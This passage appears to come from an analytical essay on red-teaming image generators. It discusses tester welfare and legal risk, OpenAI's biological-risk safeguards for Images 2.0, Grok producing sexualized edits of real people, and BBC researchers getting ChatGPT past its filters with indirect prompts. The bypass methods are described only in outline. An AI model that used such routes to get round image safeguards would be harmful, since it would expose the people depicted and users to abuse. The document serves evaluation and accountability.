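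Measuring a guardrail's recall can take hundreds of violative images, and if three people label each one, the number of viewings triples. Having a program sort the images first would reduce the viewings, because people could then check only the uncertain cases and a random sample of the rest, which is enough to estimate the program's error rate. Labelers can also start with small, blurred or gray versions and open the full picture only when they need to, although age and identity are harder to judge that way. Developers can easily offer short shifts and the right to stop at any time.

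Testers also bear legal risk personally, because prosecutors may charge the person who types the prompt. The informed consent that Ahmad and colleagues recommend should therefore cover the legal risk as well as the images. Pixel Envy notes that AI companies often outsource red teaming to contractors in developing countries. An American safe harbor wouldn't protect those workers from their own countries' laws, and a company's immunity might not extend to its subcontractors unless the law said so. A developer should let people generate, view or store the images only after confirming that they have legal protection.

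## What testing has changed in launches, and what it has missed

Red teaming costs money, delays products and exposes testers to disturbing images and sometimes to prosecution, so it ought to make the released product safer, but that is hard to prove. The cleanest experiment would be to release a tested and an untested copy of a product and count the prohibited images that users made with each. Developers are unlikely to do that, so the evidence is indirect and varies greatly in strength.

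### How strong the evidence is

The best evidence of testing's effect is a measured fall in policy-violating images between two versions tested on the same prompts, such as the 77% to 98% reduction that Black Forest Labs reported between FLUX.2 checkpoints. Even this doesn't show how much the outside testers contributed, because a developer would do some safety training without them. The developer could measure their contribution by fine-tuning one copy of a checkpoint with the red team's findings and another without them, then testing both on new prompts. That would cost far less than training a second model from scratch.

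OpenAI's comparison of Images 2.5 with Images 2.0 is similar evidence about a whole product. On prompts written to produce hateful images, the share that resulted in a safe image rose from 82.7% with Images 2.0 to 87.7% with one version of Images 2.5 and 89.5% with the other. The company made 60 comparisons across harms, outcomes and versions, and 12 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about three, so some of the improvement is probably real, although the comparisons overlap. But users were shown a violative image on 0.36% of the hate prompts with all three models. OpenAI doesn't link the improvement to anything a red team found.

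A safeguard added because of a particular finding is good evidence that testing mattered, but weaker evidence of how much it helped. For example, OpenAI strengthened DALL·E's defenses after red teamers got past them with visual substitutes. Developers need a second test to learn how many prohibited pictures such a safeguard stops.

A delayed or restricted release shows that the company took a problem seriously enough to give up time or customers. It doesn't make the product safer unless the company fixes something in the meantime. CybersecAsia reports that OpenAI postponed an "Adult Mode" for ChatGPT after internal concerns that it could increase risks for younger users. Those concerns may have come from testing, or staff may have raised them without testing. Restrictions can also have commercial motives. Black Forest Labs' non-commercial license for its most capable open models requires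 filtering, but it presumably also protects the company's paid business.

General statements by developers are the weakest evidence. In its card for Images 2.0, OpenAI says it has "continuously improved" its safety classifier and policies. This is probably true, but without figures from before and after, readers can't tell a large improvement from a trivial one. Alice's claim that its work made Black Forest Labs' models safer has the same weakness.

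### The biological-risk test of Images 2.0

OpenAI's biological-risk test of Images 2.0 is one of the clearest public examples of testing that changed the launch of an image generator. ChatGPT already had safeguards against text that could help someone make a biological weapon, but a picture can contain the same instructions. This risk had become realistic because Images 2.0 drew detail and dense text better than earlier versions, and its thinking mode could look up facts on the web.

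OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to check infographics from Images 2.0, and the expert found a few accurate enough to potentially help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" capability level for biology that calls for stricter safeguards. The company decided to apply those safeguards to Images 2.0, though it didn't claim that the model had reached this level.

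OpenAI's existing biological-risk policy wasn't designed for pictures, so the company wrote a version for images and had its safety reasoning model apply it to everything that went into or came out of the generator. OpenAI describes no change to the image model itself, so the model can presumably still draw what worried the expert, and the company relied on the guardrail to block such images.

OpenAI's test set of 772 images was large enough to measure a recall of about 95% to within about 1.5 percentage points, but the company says only that the guardrail's recall and precision were comparable to those of its text systems.

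The precision claim is also puzzling. If all 772 images violated the policy, every block would be correct and precision would be 100%. OpenAI must have included some permitted images or measured precision on another set, but it doesn't say which. Permitted images matter a lot here because the policy covers every picture, and a teacher's diagram of how a toxin affects nerve cells may look much like a prohibited one.

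For Images 2.5, OpenAI instead gave the model questions from biology tests for language models and had it draw its reasoning and answers. Neither version crossed the High threshold. OpenAI tested cybersecurity in the same way. It had dismissed that risk for Images 2.0 without a test because, it said, image models can't write and run code in the way an attack would require.

The expert judged whether a picture could teach a novice something dangerous, while the later question test checked whether the model could answer set questions correctly. A model might do badly on the questions but still draw a useful infographic if the prompt or a web search supplied the facts. It might also score lower because it had to fit its reasoning into a picture. But OpenAI can repeat the question test exactly, whereas another expert might have judged the infographics differently.

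OpenAI reported each test for a different model, so the results don't show that Images 2.5 is less dangerous than Images 2.0. OpenAI kept the stricter safeguards as a precaution, which seems right, since nothing in the new test contradicted the expert. However, the safeguards may block permitted science pictures, and OpenAI doesn't say how often. If it ever wants to remove them, it should first repeat the expert review on the new model with the safeguards off.

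Testing seems to deserve some credit for the stricter safeguards. OpenAI says that it chose them because of the expert's judgment, and it would have had little other reason to treat an image generator as a High-capability biology model. However, it might have extended its biological policy for text to images even without the testing.

### Grok and the images of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes a study by the nonprofit AI Forensics, based on posts from December 25 to January 1. The study found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images. Of these, 81% showed women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. "Minimal attire" includes ordinary swimwear, and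 a program judged the ages, so the study didn't measure how many images were illegal. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said that Grok had at one point made more than 6,000 sexualized images an hour.

Dufresne published the results of a months-long investigation in June 2026. He found that xAI had launched the image tool without proper safeguards and without considering the harm to people's privacy, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. Mondaq's *What The OPC’s Grok Decision Means For Your Organization* reports that the tool came out in July 2025, but xAI didn't complete a privacy impact assessment until March 2026. Dufresne found that the assessment "did not accurately reflect" the risks. A privacy impact assessment is a written analysis rather than a red-team test, but a company that writes one before launch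 has to consider what users might do with photographs of other people.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One of them called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as low risk. Vergnolle is arguing for tougher enforcement, but she bases this criticism on X's own reports. She also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

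None of these accounts describes a red-team test before launch, but xAI may still have run one. If it did, its testers may have missed the problem, or they may have reported it and the company launched anyway. Competent testers seem unlikely to have missed it, because Vergnolle describes users getting these images with a photograph and a few simple words, which is one of the first things a red team would try. BetaKit mentions a lawsuit by a former engineer who claims that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, though the claim is unproven and may have nothing to do with images.

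If nobody tested the product, a rule requiring tests would help prevent another case like this. If somebody tested it and management ignored the results, the rule would also have to give someone the power to delay the launch.

X made its first changes in January. It announced measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, and promised to stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear where this is illegal (Storey, *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue*). Anews' *Groks AI image generation tool violated Canadian privacy law* (2026) reports that xAI later agreed to look for sexualized deepfakes regularly instead of waiting for reports.

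The speed of the January changes suggests that xAI added checks around the model rather than retraining it. The main failure seems to have been missing guardrails, as Dufresne also found. But the model had to be able to draw the images, and X's policy was probably at fault too, because blocking some images only where they were illegal implied that X would allow them elsewhere. The reported findings don't show how often the model alone would have produced such images, so outsiders can't tell how much retraining would have helped.

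According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters found that even with the new guardrails, Grok still made sexualized images of people when users said the subjects hadn't consented. X's January announcement covered only Grok on X. In October, CNA reported further restrictions on the standalone Grok service, including one to stop users in the UK from generating pornography. A red team would therefore have had to test both services.

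Dufresne recommended that xAI suspend the image generator until it could show that its safeguards worked. The company refused, and he had no power to force it. It did agree to provide quarterly reports and independent audits, with evidence that its safeguards were effective.

*Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom is investigating, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. By mid-October, Ofcom had gathered extensive evidence but had not issued a provisional finding. A large fine for failing to update the assessment would give other companies a strong financial reason to assess image tools before launch.

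### Prohibited images from ChatGPT

OpenAI had tested its image products and published some of the results, but outsiders still found failures. CybersecAsia summarizes a 2026 BBC investigation in which researchers got ChatGPT to produce gruesome and sexual pictures with prompts that didn't openly ask for them. The researchers found the weakness on January 1 and told OpenAI on January 28. After the BBC contacted the company, OpenAI said it had added safeguards, but people familiar with the testing said small variations of the prompts still worked.

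OpenAI treated the pictures as prohibited, so the policy wasn't at fault in this case. The model drew them, and the check on finished pictures evidently failed to stop them. The text check is harder to blame, because the prompts didn't explicitly ask for violence or sex.

OpenAI never claimed a failure rate of zero in its published results, so these pictures don't contradict them. CybersecAsia doesn't give the number of attempts, so no failure rate can be calculated to compare with OpenAI's. The pictures are more useful as evidence about the repair, since the adjusted filter seems to have stopped every prompt in the complaint but left similar prompts working. To avoid this, OpenAI could ask the researchers for new variations and test the filter on them without showing them to the staff who work on the fix.

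The researchers reported the weakness to OpenAI about 12 weeks before the company published its card for Images 2.0. In the card, OpenAI says it trained its safety classifier to address feedback it had collected. The card doesn't mention this weakness, so readers can't tell whether the company tested the new product for it. A list of previously reported failures, with a new test result for each, would show this without revealing any prompts.

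Some failures will appear only after launch, however good the testing is. Suppose a weakness produces a prohibited picture once in every 100,000 images. A red team that makes 3,000 images has about a 3% chance of seeing it, but a product that makes 4 billion images a week would produce about 40,000 such pictures weekly. Skilled testers do better than chance because they look for weak points, but they can't try everything. A failure after launch is therefore much stronger evidence of poor testing when it was easy to find, as Grok's was.

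### The charge of "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues argued that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk comes close to security theater, which reassures people without protecting them. They drew on six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers. They still see some value in red teaming, which in all six exercises exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

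The exercises mainly involved language models such as GPT-4 and Claude, so the conclusions apply to image testing only by analogy. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions also rest on what companies chose to disclose. Still, several of the criticisms fit the published evidence on image generators.

Vague scope is one reason testing misses harms. Feffer and colleagues found that broad instructions to look for "harmful" behavior were more common than specific goals. Some testers with limited time kept returning to harms that were easy to produce, so those that were harder to produce may have gone untested. A report from such an exercise could contain dozens of examples of one harm and none of another, and readers might wrongly conclude that the second isn't a problem. Cinder's tests of FLUX.2 are less open to this criticism because they concentrated on NCII and CSAM.

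The critics also object to how companies choose what to publish. Only three of the six exercises led to public examples of harmful output, and none came with a full account of its costs. The need to keep secret the attacks that still work doesn't explain why the costs are missing, or why Black Forest Labs published only relative violative rates for FLUX.2.

Feffer and colleagues argue that a company's own staff may never recommend blocking a release because they have conflicting interests, while outsiders might recommend it but usually can't enforce it. Outsiders paid by the developer also have a conflict of interest, since a firm that wants another contract has a reason to write a gentle report. Independent researchers avoid this conflict, but they rarely get to test a commercial model without its filters. A better contract would let paid testers publish results that the developer dislikes.

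None of the six exercises led to a decision not to release the model, but this is weak evidence that testing never stops a launch. Even if one exercise in five stopped a launch, there would be a 26% chance that none of the six did. Companies also mostly publish reports on models they release, so a test that ended a project would rarely become public.

I think the strongest criticism is about what happens after the test.

 

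Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a company had fixed the problems its testers found. When outsiders can't check this, a company can cite the red teaming as a mark of approval even if it didn't act on the results.

The Tech Coalition warns against the opposite mistake of rewarding whichever company reports the fewest failures. Suppose one developer writes 1,000 easy prompts and reports five failures, while another writes 10,000 difficult ones and reports 400. If regulators and newspapers punish the second developer, it will probably write fewer and easier prompts next time. Comparing failure rates doesn't solve this, because the prompts differ. The coalition notes that a company may report more failures because it tested more harms or got better at detecting them, so readers should ask how good the testing was and what changed as a result.

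The case of Grok supports this argument. A company that doesn't assess a product has no failures to report, and X's reports to the EU listed no failures for Grok.

The Tech Coalition represents technology companies, which benefit when people read their failures generously, and its argument has limits. A new model is worse on a test if it produces more violative images than the old one on the same prompts, with the same labeling and a difference too large to be chance. The argument also doesn't justify secrecy. The coalition says that missing context limits the conclusions people can draw from a result, and Feffer and colleagues make a similar point about reporting.

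### What a useful public report would contain

Feffer and colleagues want every report to cover at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the developer changed, and any other relevant evaluations. The Tech Coalition also wants to know why the company ran the test and whether its methods have changed since the last report. For an image generator, a useful report would include:

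- the checkpoint tested and the guardrails that were on
- the harms tested, and any that the company knowingly left out
- who the testers were, who paid them and how long they had
- the number of prompts and images for each harm and type of attack, with edits of uploaded pictures counted separately
- the violative rate of the model alone, the end-to-end failure rate and the over-refusal rate
- who or what labeled the images, and how often people agreed with the labels
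- the failure rate that would have delayed the launch, and when the company chose it
- results before and after each fix, on prompts that nobody used to develop it
- failures that users, researchers or journalists have found since the last report

The last item should be separate from the red team's own findings. The Tech Coalition's reporting framework already separates the two, because a prohibited picture that only a tester saw has not reached the public.

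A company could disclose everything on the list without publishing a working prompt. Failure rates for each type of attack might show abusers which attacks to focus on, but the company could say that it is withholding those rates until it has fixed the weakness.

OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 includes results for each harm, a comparison with the previous product and a short statement of limitations. It leaves out the number of prompts, the over-refusal rate, any human check of the automated labels and the failure rate that would have stopped the release. OpenAI could easily add the number of prompts, since it needed that number to calculate the percentages.

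xAI's quarterly reports to Canada's privacy commissioner would be a good place to start. The company could take photographs of consenting adult volunteers, run the same set of editing requests every quarter, add some new ones each time, and publish separate failure rates for Grok on X and the standalone service.
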